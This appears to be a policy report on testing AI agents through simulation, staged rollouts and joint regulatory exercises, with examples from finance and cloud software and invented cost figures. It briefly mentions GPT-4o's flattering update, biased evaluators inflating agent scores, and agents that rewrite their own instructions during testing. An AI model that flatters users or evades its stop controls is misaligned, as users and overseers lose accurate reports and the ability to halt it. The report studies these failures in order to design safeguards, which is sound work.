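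The test also needs enough firms. With n agents, the first round takes the fall to 5 + 0.5n per cent, which exceeds 8% only if n is at least seven. In a joint test with six of the ten firms, the fall would stop at exactly 8% and the system would look safe. The FCA planned groups of roughly five to ten firms for AI Live Testing, so a group might be large enough. But it wanted the groups to represent the variety of the financial sector, and an agent that makes payments may never deal with a program that explains credit scores. A joint test would need firms that compete in the same market, or stand-ins for the missing ones.

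The Bank of England has run an exercise along these lines, with people making the decisions. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, it described one severe market shock to dozens of banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms, and asked each how it would respond. It then assessed how their combined responses would affect the market, and went back to the firms for a second round. Some firms had planned to raise cash by borrowing from banks against government bonds, but the banks were less willing to lend than those firms expected.

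The exercise is good evidence for the reply, because each firm's plan could look sensible by itself, and the mismatch became clear only when someone compared the borrowers' plans with the lenders'. It also put no customer's money at risk. However, it looked for weaknesses in how firms would respond to a crisis and did not test AI agents. It also relied on what firms said they would do, which may differ from what they would do under pressure.

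With agents, the regulator could run the software instead of asking about it. It could repeat the same shock hundreds of times and vary how similar the agents are, which would also help the Bank's planned work on herding. People would still have to take part, because managers might switch their agents off in a crisis, and if many firms did so, the market could be left without buyers. CNA reported that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, said in June 2026 that the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A joint test should include these safeguards too, because the trading halts of August 2015 showed how safeguards can affect each other.

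Shared artificial data would be of limited help because a fixed set of invented prices, like a replay, doesn't react when the agents sell. In the bond example, data that showed a 5% fall and then a flat price would never set off the second round of sales, however many firms used it. The regulator would have to supply an artificial market whose prices respond to the agents' trades. If that market left out an important reaction, every firm would pass for the same wrong reason, and the regulator's approval might make them more confident than separate tests would have.

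A live test that brings firms together has a different weakness, which is that the new agents may rarely deal with each other. If eight firms each enrol 1,000 customers in a market of 10 million, only 0.08% of people have a new agent, and if people deal with each other at random, fewer than one in a million dealings would involve two new agents. The regulator could learn far more from the same 8,000 customers if their agents dealt mainly with each other, as in a trial confined to one town, but it would have to accept a greater risk to those customers.

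A joint exercise would also face practical obstacles. The FCA promises to keep sandbox proposals confidential, so firms would probably want the regulator to run their agents itself and not pass them to rivals. Many agents rely on models from outside suppliers, and several respondents to the FCA's consultation said that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to explain how those models work. The results would also go out of date quickly. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between the start of his review in late 2025 and its publication in July 2026. An exercise that took a year to organise could test agents that most of the firms had already replaced.

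## What each method costs

Simulation and staged rollout both take money and time. A joint exercise might take a year, during which firms either hold back their agents or release them without the test. Either method can give a wrong result that stops a good release or lets a bad one through. A rollout also exposes real people to harm during the test, which a simulation normally avoids.

### Money and delay

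The cost of running a simulation depends on the number of agents, the length of each run and the number of runs. Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders gave three agents up to four hours in each of 120 runs per model, or up to 1,440 agent-hours per model. The cost in dollars is harder to establish. In the largest market that Zhang and colleagues simulated, 2,000 agents traded for 30 simulated days, or 60,000 agent-days per run. If each agent-day used 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text that suppliers charge for) at $2 per million, a run would cost $600 and 100 runs would cost $60,000. The token count and price are assumptions.

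On those assumptions, computing may cost less than the staff needed to write the market's rules, build stand-ins for missing firms and check the results against real records. The computing cost can still grow quickly, because if every agent writes to every other, doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of messages.

The main costs of a staged rollout are monitoring and people's time. Li and colleagues report that Microsoft's monitoring system for Azure analysed more than 20 terabytes of data a day. Google warns that it takes time and analysis to decide how much change in each metric is acceptable, and that engineers have to revisit these limits as the service changes. A small pilot of agents can be much cheaper. Project Deal gave its participants $6,900 in total, not counting the cost of staff and computing.

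Delays range from minutes to about a year. More than a fifth of Azure's rollouts lasted over 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. Its monitoring system took about five minutes to reach a quick decision and about three hours to reach a more thorough one. The monitoring system more than halved the time to update the whole fleet, partly because staff no longer had to resolve suspicious alarms through long e-mail exchanges. The FCA's sandbox takes about a year from application to final report.

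A slow rollout can also leave people exposed to a danger that the release would remove. In early 2018, Microsoft had to protect millions of machines from Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in processors, so releasing the fix slowly would have been risky. A simulation takes time too, but a developer can build much of the artificial market while still working on the agent.

### Harm during the test and wrong verdicts

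The harm in a live test depends on how many people it reaches and how quickly the operator stops it. Knight Capital lost roughly $10 million a minute during its 45-minute failure. If the losses built up evenly, the firm would already have lost about $50 million when an alarm went off after five minutes. An analysis that took three hours would have come too late to prevent any of the losses.

Making an alarm more sensitive causes more false alarms. Google notes that strict limits stop good releases, while loose ones let bad releases through. According to Li and colleagues, teams with few engineers often want only alarms that are worth investigating, while teams running critical services need to catch every real fault. For the Meltdown and Spectre update, Microsoft set its system to miss as few faults as possible and had enough engineers to check the false alarms.

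False alarms can be common even when a test rarely stops a good release. Suppose 10 of every 100 releases are defective, and a test catches 60% of those but also stops 5% of the good ones. On average, it stops 6 defective releases and 4.5 good ones, so 43% of its alarms are false.

One fault can also cause both kinds of wrong verdict. Li and colleagues describe an update that deleted an important folder but caused no immediate trouble. When a later update to different software tried to use the folder and failed, the monitoring system blamed that update. Agents could make such mistakes more common, because one agent's bad message may cause trouble only after several others have acted on it.

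When a simulation produces a false failure, the developer has to investigate and may delay the release, but nobody outside the test suffers. A false pass can do more damage than not testing if the developer relies on it to skip the early stages of a rollout.

### Who bears the harm

The people who use an agent in a pilot can agree to the risk, but their trading partners and bystanders usually have no say. In the earlier energy example, a 5% release saves each household with an agent 85 cents a month and costs every other household 15 cents. For every 100 households, the five users gain a total of $4.25 a month, while the 95 households that never agreed to the pilot lose $14.25.

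Bystanders are hard to compensate. A developer can refund a customer whose agent bought the wrong plan, but it may not know which households paid 15 cents more, and the households may not know either. Harm to bystanders can also be serious. Waymo's stalled vehicles delayed an ambulance, and the person waiting for it may never have ridden in a robotaxi.

Live tests can harm bystanders outside the pilot, but releasing the agent to everyone without one would expose the same people to more harm. It is therefore better to simulate first where possible, and to count losses outside the pilot when deciding whether to continue. Simulation usually doesn't harm bystanders at all, although the attack on Hugging Face shows that this depends on keeping the agents contained.

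### When rollback fails

A staged rollout limits harm only if the operator can stop the agent and repair most of the damage it has already done. Payments are hard to recover once the recipient has passed the money on. Suppose a faulty agent pays the wrong supplier, and the supplier's own agent immediately uses the money to buy stock. Taking the payment back may leave the supplier unable to pay for goods it ordered in good faith. The developer can reduce this risk by holding payments for a day before they become final, but this makes the agent slower for everyone.

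Disclosed information is harder still to recover. If a shopping agent reveals the highest price its user would pay, the seller can keep using that figure after the developer withdraws the agent. Replacing the leaked information works for a password but not for a medical history.

Other parties may also have adapted. Sellers who have learned that rivals match every price cut may keep their prices high after the pricing agents are withdrawn. A company that closed its telephone desk because customers' agents placed all the orders can't reopen it quickly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of language models, which may be impossible to withdraw from secondary schools even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

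### An expected-loss calculation

A simple calculation, here with invented figures, can combine most of these costs. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of a defect that would cost $100 million at full scale. A simulation costs $1 million and catches half of such defects before they harm anyone. A staged rollout costs $0.5 million in delay and catches 60% of them, but only after each has done $5 million of harm.

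| Choice | Cost of testing | Expected loss from the defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | $0 | 10% × $100m = $10m | $10m |
| Simulation only | $1m | 10% × 50% × $100m = $5m | $6m |
| Staged rollout only | $0.5m | 10% × (60% × $5m + 40% × $100m) = $4.3m | $4.8m |
| Both, if their misses are independent | $1.5m | 10% × 50% × (60% × $5m + 40% × $100m) = $2.15m | $3.65m |
| Both, if the rollout would have caught everything the simulation catches | $1.5m | 10% × (10% × $5m + 40% × $100m) = $4.05m | $5.55m |

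Adding the simulation to the rollout lowers the total from $4.8 million to $3.65 million if the two methods miss defects independently, but raises it to $5.55 million if the simulation misses every defect that the rollout misses. In the second case, the simulation costs $1 million and saves only $0.25 million, because it finds only defects that the rollout would have found later.

A second method is therefore worth its cost mainly when it catches failures that the first misses. In this example, the simulation saves as much as it costs if it catches about a fifth of the defects that would get past the rollout. If it caught all of those defects, and still caught half of all defects, the total would fall to $1.75 million. A developer can estimate the overlap by checking which past faults each method caught, although the records may not include faults that both missed.

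The ranking depends on the kind of failure. If the defect appears only when many people use the agent, the rollout might catch 10% of such defects instead of 60%. Its total cost would then be $9.55 million, compared with $6 million for simulation alone. The ranking also depends on how much harm a rollback can undo. If each defect that the rollout catches has already done $25 million of lasting harm instead of $5 million, the rollout costs $6 million, the same as simulation alone.

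The table leaves out false alarms, which are good releases that the test stops by mistake. Suppose a stricter limit raises the share of defects that the rollout catches from 60% to 70%, but also raises the share of good releases it stops from 5% to 20%. Catching the extra defects saves an average of $0.95 million per release. The extra false alarms affect 13.5% of all releases, so the stricter limit is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs less than about $7 million.

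### Why developers may test too little

The calculation includes everyone's losses, but a developer may count only its own. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer who chooses how novel to make an algorithm and whether to try it on a small group before full release. A more novel algorithm brings more benefit, but its harm to everyone else is more uncertain. Guerreiro and colleagues find that requiring a regulator's approval is not enough, because developers still have a reason to build algorithms that are too risky.

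Making developers pay for all the harm would solve this problem in the 2023 model, but a company can't pay more than it has. If the developer in the table had $20 million, immediate release would cost it $2 million on average, the staged rollout $1.6 million, and both methods together $2.05 million, even if their misses were independent. It would choose the rollout alone, although society would be better off with both. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend combining mandatory testing with liability. They find that this comes close to the best possible outcome when testing is cheap, even if developers can't pay for all the harm.

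Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles reach a different conclusion in a later version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which assumes that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that a regulator can't observe their beliefs. Liability then fails even if the developer could pay in full. If the developer in the table thought the chance of a defect was 2% instead of 10%, it would expect the rollout to cost $1.36 million and both methods $1.93 million, so it would again skip the simulation. The later version recommends that the regulator require a limited test and then approve or forbid full release based on the results. If nobody can reverse a release, the regulator should allow or forbid it at the start.

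Both versions make generous assumptions about how much small tests reveal. In the 2023 model, the harm to each household grows with the square of the number of users, yet a test on a tiny group reveals it completely, which is implausible for a density-dependent failure. In the 2026 version, the chance that a test is informative is (m/κ)^α, where m is the number of users in the test, κ is the number needed for certainty and α is below 1. With α = 0.5, a test with 5% of the number needed for certainty has a 22% chance of being informative.

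For a failure that needs two new agents to meet, the exponent would be about 2, and the same test would have a 0.25% chance. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that some testing is always worthwhile when an algorithm looks too risky for immediate release, but that conclusion depends on the first few users providing a lot of information.

### How fast to release

Acemoglu and Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that might turn out to be dangerous. In their model, many sectors can each switch to the new technology, which improves faster than the old one. A disaster may strike at an unknown date, and a sector using the new technology at that point may be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever happen. In their example, that probability starts at 20%, and a disaster that does happen arrives after 20 years on average.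 The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

It is therefore best to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. If half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8%. Faster progress delays full adoption because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and because the distant future becomes so valuable that a short wait loses relatively little. With the same numbers, the adoption rule implies that the safest sectors would start earlier under faster growth, after about 9 years instead of 18.

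Firms that bear only part of the damage from a new technology adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use at rates that vary by sector, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough. They call the ban a regulatory sandbox, which is different from the FCA's supervised tests.

Their advice depends on the assumption that society learns about harms as time passes, however few sectors adopt the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with "learning by doing", in which only real use can reveal the harm. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

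The table applies Gans's model to a technology that brings a benefit of 1 per unit of use in each period but, if harmful, does damage of 4. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first, and a lab has a 50% chance of detecting a real harm. The percentages are calculated from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 draft rather than taken from its printed solutions, because two of those solutions don't follow from the payoffs.

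| Source of learning | Can society reverse adoption? | Best adoption now, if the chance of harm is 20% | Best adoption now, if it is 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| Real use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Real use | No | 69% | 45% |
| Lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Lab | No | 0% | 0% |

At 27%, the expected damage is slightly greater than the benefit, so a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt the technology. If society can learn only from use and can reverse adoption, the planner accepts a small expected loss now to find out whether the technology is safe. If adoption is permanent, the planner adopts less, because society can't undo a harm once it finds it. If a lab can find the harm, exposing people early gains nothing.

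Spending money to limit harm can weaken the case for early adoption. Gans finds that when society learns from use and can reverse adoption, less severe harm makes learning less valuable, because there is less harm to avoid. Limits on an agent's spending might therefore make a developer less willing to pay for a large trial, even though they make the trial safer.

Gans's model and that of Guerreiro and colleagues both overstate the value of small releases when failures depend on density. In Gans's model, a 5% release has a 5% chance of revealing a harm, but it would have no chance of revealing a failure that begins only at 10%. To learn about such a failure from use, a planner would have to exceed the threshold somewhere, perhaps in a few separate towns, and accept the damage there.

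Gans also warns that a lab may be able to find only the direct effects of AI, not what happens once people change their behaviour in response. A simulated population can include some of those reactions. But if it leaves out the one that matters, a planner who takes each year of lab testing without a failure as good news will become more confident without learning anything about the danger.

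## How software, finance and agent developers combine the methods

A team that uses both simulation and staged release must decide what counts as passing each step, who can stop the release, and how to revise earlier steps after an unexpected result in a later one. Large software companies have developed their own rules for this, and financial firms have some rules set by law, while developers of AI agents mostly have proposals to choose from.

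### Azure's layers and stages

Li and colleagues describe four layers that protect Microsoft's Azure cloud service: testing before release, a policy that fixes the stages of a rollout, monitors on individual components, and a global monitor (Gandalf) that compares signals from the whole system. The component monitors catch obvious, immediate faults. Gandalf is meant to catch faults they can miss, which include a fault that looks minor in each place but is serious across many regions, a memory leak that takes hours to cause problems, and a change that breaks the service at the other end of a call.

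A change passes through staging, canary and pilot, then lightly used regions, busier regions, one region of each pair, and finally the other. Paired regions hold copies of each other's data, so if the new version damages one copy, customers still have the other.

In the early stages of an Azure rollout, according to Microsoft's blog, engineers test a change on their own machines and then in a shared environment, where teams such as computing, networking and storage run their new versions together under artificial traffic. The canary stage uses two complete regions with real customers, some of them outsiders whom Microsoft has invited. This is closer to giving a new agent to a whole town than to giving it to 5% of users everywhere, because parts that depend on each other can all receive the change. The pilot stage adds more kinds of hardware.

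Microsoft's central policy sets how long a change must wait at each stage, and developers can't shorten the wait even if they think the change is harmless. The wait exposes the software to office workers in the morning and gamers in the evening. If the global monitor returns a "no-go" result, the deployment system stops the rollout and the responsible team receives a ticket with the evidence. Microsoft can speed up the process in an emergency, such as a critical security flaw. After outages, it adds health signals to the ones it monitors.

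### Configuration and shared code

Cloudflare's outages in late 2025 came from configuration changes that were not released gradually. Cloudflare says that, since its 2026 reforms, it puts most such changes through the same process as new software. A tool called Snapstone packages a change, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and reverses the change if something goes wrong. Engineers can add other risky kinds of configuration to the system as they find them.

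If a server can't read a new configuration file, it now keeps using the last one that worked where possible. This is sensible for the bot-detection data behind the November outage, but an agent's developer would have to be more careful. A purchasing agent that falls back on yesterday's price list may order at outdated prices, and one unreadable file could cause every agent to make the same mistake at once. The developer should therefore simulate the fallback with all the agents using it.

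When Cloudflare updates the system that runs customers' own programs, it starts with its free customers. This protects the most critical traffic but puts more of the risk on the free customers. They may also use the service differently from large companies, in which case a clean result among them is weaker evidence of how the update will perform later in the rollout.

Cloudflare also turns incidents into written coding rules. AI reviewers check new code against the rules, and a person must review anything they flag. One rule bans a programming shortcut that crashes the program when an error occurs. Cloudflare says such rules would have stopped both outages before release. This is plausible because the rules target the mistakes that caused those outages, but it doesn't show how many future outages they will prevent.

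Cloudflare also found that an outage could lock its engineers out of the tools for fixing the network, because they reached those tools through the company's own security products. Only a handful of people had another way in. The company built backup access for 18 important services and rehearsed with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. People with the authority to stop an agent similarly need to check that the stop mechanism still works when the agent's own systems fail.

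Uber had a different problem, since one change to shared code can reach services run by hundreds of teams. Uber's *Controlling the Rollout of Large-Scale Monorepo Changes* reports that 1.4% of 500,000 changes to one body of code affected more than 100 services, and 0.3% affected more than 1,000. An update to a language model that many different agents use would pose much the same problem.

Each Uber service could already detect problems and roll back by itself, but some missed faults that others caught. Uber now ranks its services from tier 5, the least critical, to tier 0. The system automatically releases a change to a tier only after enough services in the next less critical tier have deployed it successfully. If too many fail, the system flags the change, notifies its author and blocks further releases that don't include a fix.

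Uber used a simulator to decide how cautious its staged rollout rules should be. The simulator combined records of past releases with each team's settings, such as the hours when it allowed updates, to predict how long services would wait. Under the original rules, tier 1 services would have waited at least 40 hours, and Uber wanted every service unblocked within 24 hours. It adjusted the rules until the simulator predicted that they would meet this target, and the next few large changes went roughly as predicted. Because the simulator predicts only delays, this result isn't evidence that simulation can predict systemic harm. It is still a rare published case of a team recording how it expected a staged rollout to go and then checking the outcome.

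### Supplying the rare trigger

A short canary release will probably miss a crisis, and a quiet period reveals little about how a system behaves in one. Engineers can imitate a crisis through *fault injection*, deliberately breaking part of a system to see how the rest responds. Microsoft periodically does this in its canary regions, or rehearses recovery from a disaster that disables all or part of a region.

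Microsoft describes these exercises as practice in detecting and recovering from failures, and doesn't report how many unknown faults the exercises have found. A drill tests only the chosen event, so engineers who disable one region learn little about two regions failing together.

Agent developers lag behind those in software and finance. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) says that frameworks for building agents rarely let testers inject faults such as a slow tool or an unreachable service. It cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered qualities such as security, speed and resilience, and most of those tests were about security. Researchers have begun to build fault-injection tests for single agents and for groups, but no common method yet covers tools, memory and messages between agents. A developer can still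 test some faults by putting a small program between the agents and their tools that delays, drops or corrupts some of the replies.

### Rules for trading algorithms

In finance, some of these steps are legal duties. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm to run a conformance test before an algorithm trades, to check that it reads the exchange's data properly and that its orders interact with the exchange's matching system as intended. The firm must also check, in an environment separate from live trading, that the algorithm behaves as intended, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm can use an exchange's or supplier's test environment, but it remains responsible for the test.

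A person designated by senior management must then authorise the release. Before the release, the firm must set limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of trading venues it uses. According to the regulation's preamble, these limits should be cautious and monitoring should be closer. Such a release amounts to a pilot, though the article on limits sets no schedule for raising them and requires no control group.

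Once a year, the firm must test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months, so the test is easier after a quiet half-year. When Facebook listed, Nasdaq's system for opening auctions met more than 12 times its test load. This rule covers investment firms, not exchanges, but the Nasdaq case shows how far a real peak can exceed a planned one. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. Doing so could have shortened Knight Capital's failure in 2012, but it wouldn't have reversed the trades already made. The UK has its own copy of these rules, the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017).

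The articles on testing apply to each firm separately, and none requires firms to test their algorithms together. Testing at double the normal volume doesn't make up for this. In the earlier example of ten bond-trading agents, one agent tested alone at twice its normal volume would pass, even though all ten at normal volume would start a second round of selling.

A regulator could run a joint exercise, or an exchange that already offers a test environment could invite several firms to use it on the same day. Firms could then properly check whether they meet their duty to avoid contributing to disorderly trading.

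### Proposed sequences for AI agents

Reid and colleagues propose four stages: simple simulated scenarios, sandboxed tests under realistic constraints, a pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. Before moving to the next stage, a developer should check that the latest evidence agrees with the evidence from earlier stages, and investigate any discrepancy. That would include an agent doing better than expected in a pilot. Reid and colleagues assume that one organisation controls all the agents, so they don't explain how to test agents that deal with other firms.

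Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend six steps in a survey of agent safety:

1. Rerun known failures and near-misses.
2. Simulate rare events and long tasks.
3. Let the agent use tools in a sealed environment while testers attack it.
4. Run it on real inputs in shadow mode.
5. Release a canary with fast rollback.
6. Keep monitoring, and rerun the collection of known failures after every change.

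Developers also use the records from shadow mode in the first step, so that later versions face realistic cases. Qi and colleagues set limits for these steps. For example, the agent must break no rules in the policy tests, and in simulation it might have to keep severe failures below 0.1% of high-risk scenarios. The number of failures this allows in practice depends on how common such scenarios are. If agents handle 10 million orders a day and one order in 1,000 is high-risk, a rate of 0.1% would mean ten severe failures a day.

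The limits Qi and colleagues set also mostly describe what one agent does in one task. They acknowledge that harm may come from interactions and call for tests that separate individual from collective failures, but they don't specify how to design them. They require an agent to pass the same checks before a shadow run as before a canary release, although a shadow run can't show how anyone would react to the agent.

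*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) addresses agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. The developer freezes a proposed update, tests it on fresh data, and gives it a canary release with limits on users, tools and spending. The canary needs a stop condition that the developer sets in advance and an explicit authority to stop it. The agent must not change itself during the canary, because the version being observed would then differ from the one that passed the earlier test.

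Freezing an agent's configuration during a canary makes the result easier to interpret, but it can hide failures that build slowly. Lonkar counts lasting memory as part of the configuration, so the memory is frozen too. A pricing agent might then never learn that price cuts are unprofitable, and might pass a canary it would fail if it could learn. Lonkar would allow learning during a canary if the developer justified a separate procedure for it. For pricing agents, that procedure is probably more important than the frozen canary.

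The proposal also guards against slow decline by comparing each new version's important abilities with those of a fixed earlier version. If the developer compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates could each lose one point and pass a test that allowed a one-point loss, even though the total loss would be ten points.

Lonkar tested the statistical part on simulated data. Harmful updates lowered true performance by 0.10, but a biased evaluator added 0.25 to every update's score, so they appeared to improve it by 0.15. At least one harmful update was accepted in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns of ten updates each when there was no separate check on the evaluator, and in none when there was. The check needed a lot of data. With 5,000 measurements in each sample, the method accepted only about two thirds of the good updates at this level of bias, and it took 20,000 to accept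 them all. The check would suit a case like GPT-4o's flattering update, where users' ratings were probably biased, but it needs a more trustworthy measure to compare with the ratings.

Huo and colleagues offer a checklist instead of a pipeline. It includes questions such as which of an agent's decisions need a person's approval beforehand, which need review afterwards, and which need neither. Its advice to let a failing agent reflect and try again before rolling it back deserves caution. Retrying may rescue a single agent, but thousands of agents retrying at once can keep an overloaded service from recovering.

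The sequences differ most in how much evidence supports them.

| Sequence | Who or what can stop a release | What returns to earlier steps | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | An automatic "no-go" decision | Outages lead to new health signals | Microsoft's own counts of faults caught |
| Cloudflare | Automatic rollback | Incidents become coding rules | The company's account, without failure counts |
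| Uber | An automatic block after too many failures | The author receives the flagged change | Timing forecasts matched a few releases |
| EU trading rules | The designated person, before release; the firm's power to cancel orders, afterwards | The firm must fix faults that its yearly review finds | The regulation sets duties and reports no results |
| Reid and colleagues | The organisation that runs the agents | Discrepancies lead to an investigation | Proposal |
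| Qi and colleagues | Automatic rollback when measurements cross a limit | Incidents and shadow records become tests | Proposal |
| Lonkar | An explicit authority, under a stop condition set in advance | A changed version needs fresh evidence | Proposal, with a test on invented data |

Azure's record is the best of these, but it concerns ordinary software and mostly faults that can show up in a single copy. For AI agents, the closest example to a demonstration is OpenAI's pause of its long-running model, but that case didn't involve a market.

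### A worked plan for a purchasing agent

The following plan is an untested illustration with invented figures. A company has built an agent that orders supplies for restaurants. The country has 40 separate regions, each with 10,000 restaurants and five wholesalers. Each restaurant places one order a day. Without agents, restaurants buy out of habit, and each wholesaler gets 2,000 orders a day. Each wholesaler has stock for 4,500.

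The developer first simulates one region where every restaurant uses the agent. The first version always orders from the cheapest wholesaler, which receives 10,000 orders and can't fill 5,500 of them. The developer then changes the agent to choose at random among the three cheapest. Restaurants pay slightly more on average, but the wholesalers fill every order.

The developer then subjects the simulated region to shocks: it closes one of the three cheapest wholesalers for a day, sends the agents a price list with blank fields, and interrupts the network at the busiest hour. Once the new version handles these, the developer runs it at lower levels of adoption and records the results it expects from a live release. The simulated wholesalers raise prices by 1% for every 10% increase in orders.

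| Share of the region using the agent | First version: orders at the cheapest wholesaler | New version: orders at each of the three cheapest | New version, with one of the three closed | New version: price rise at the three cheapest, normal day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,080 | 2,013 | 2,508 | 0.07% |
| 5% | 2,400 | 2,067 | 2,542 | 0.3% |
| 25% | 4,000 | 2,333 | 2,708 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 6.7% |

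Only the simulation of full adoption exposes the flaw in the first version. That version would have passed a live release at 1%, 5% and 25%, since even 4,000 orders fit within the stock of 4,500.

The pilot runs in a single region. A quarter of the region's restaurants is 2,500, or 0.6% of the country's, so the developer can observe fairly high density while exposing few people. The agent's version stays fixed throughout. An operations manager who doesn't answer to the sales team can stop the pilot, and the wholesalers have that manager's phone number.

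At 1%, the developer looks at which wholesalers the agents choose, because an extra 13 orders would be too few to distinguish from ordinary variation in the total. If the 100 agents choose independently, each of the three wholesalers should get about 33 of their orders a day and almost never more than 50. If one wholesaler got 90 in a day, that would mean the copies were choosing alike, perhaps because they all favour the first name on the list. The developer would then stop the rollout and repair the agent.

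When the rollout reaches 5%, the developer checks how well the agent works with the wholesalers' own software. Suppose the simulation predicted that two orders in 1,000 would fail. Over 20 days, 500 agents place 10,000 orders, so about 20 should fail. More than 35 failures would be very unlikely if the prediction were right, so the developer would stop the rollout. The developer also checks whether each failure now causes more failures than it did at 1%.

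When the rollout reaches 25%, the effect on the market should become visible. Each of the three cheapest wholesalers should get about 2,333 orders, and its prices should rise by about 1.7% relative to prices in similar regions without the agent. The developer decides beforehand to stop if the rise exceeds 3%. This stage lasts eight weeks to give the wholesalers time to react.

During that period, one of the three cheapest wholesalers agrees to hide its catalogue from the agents for a day. The agents should then spread their orders over the other two and the fourth-cheapest, and the fourth-cheapest's orders should rise from 1,500 to about 2,333. If they rise only to 1,900, the plan calls for a stop, even if every restaurant gets its supplies. The developer may find that many owners phoned their usual wholesaler when the agent chose an unfamiliar one, and that the simulation had left out these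 calls. It would then add them, recalculate the predictions and repeat the drill.

Success at 25% wouldn't justify a release to the whole country. The developer would raise the share to 50% and then 100% in the same region, and make a new prediction for each step.

The plan could still miss a serious failure. In its table, the three cheapest wholesalers take all 10,000 orders at full adoption, so the other two might close after some months. If one of the remaining three then had a fire, the last two would receive 5,000 orders each, and 1,000 restaurants would go without supplies. The simulation would miss this because it kept all five wholesalers in business whatever happened. Eight weeks at 25% adoption would give no sign of trouble either, because the two expensive wholesalers would still have 1,500 orders each. The plan could also miss collusion that took a year to develop among the wholesalers'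 pricing software, and any shock that nobody thought to test.

A rival company's agent could also overload a wholesaler. Suppose 30% of restaurants use the agent in this plan and another 30% use a rival's agent that always picks the cheapest wholesaler. That wholesaler would get 800 orders from people, 1,000 from the first agent and 3,000 from the second. Together, these orders are 300 more than it can fill. In its own logs, the developer would see its agents spreading their orders as predicted.
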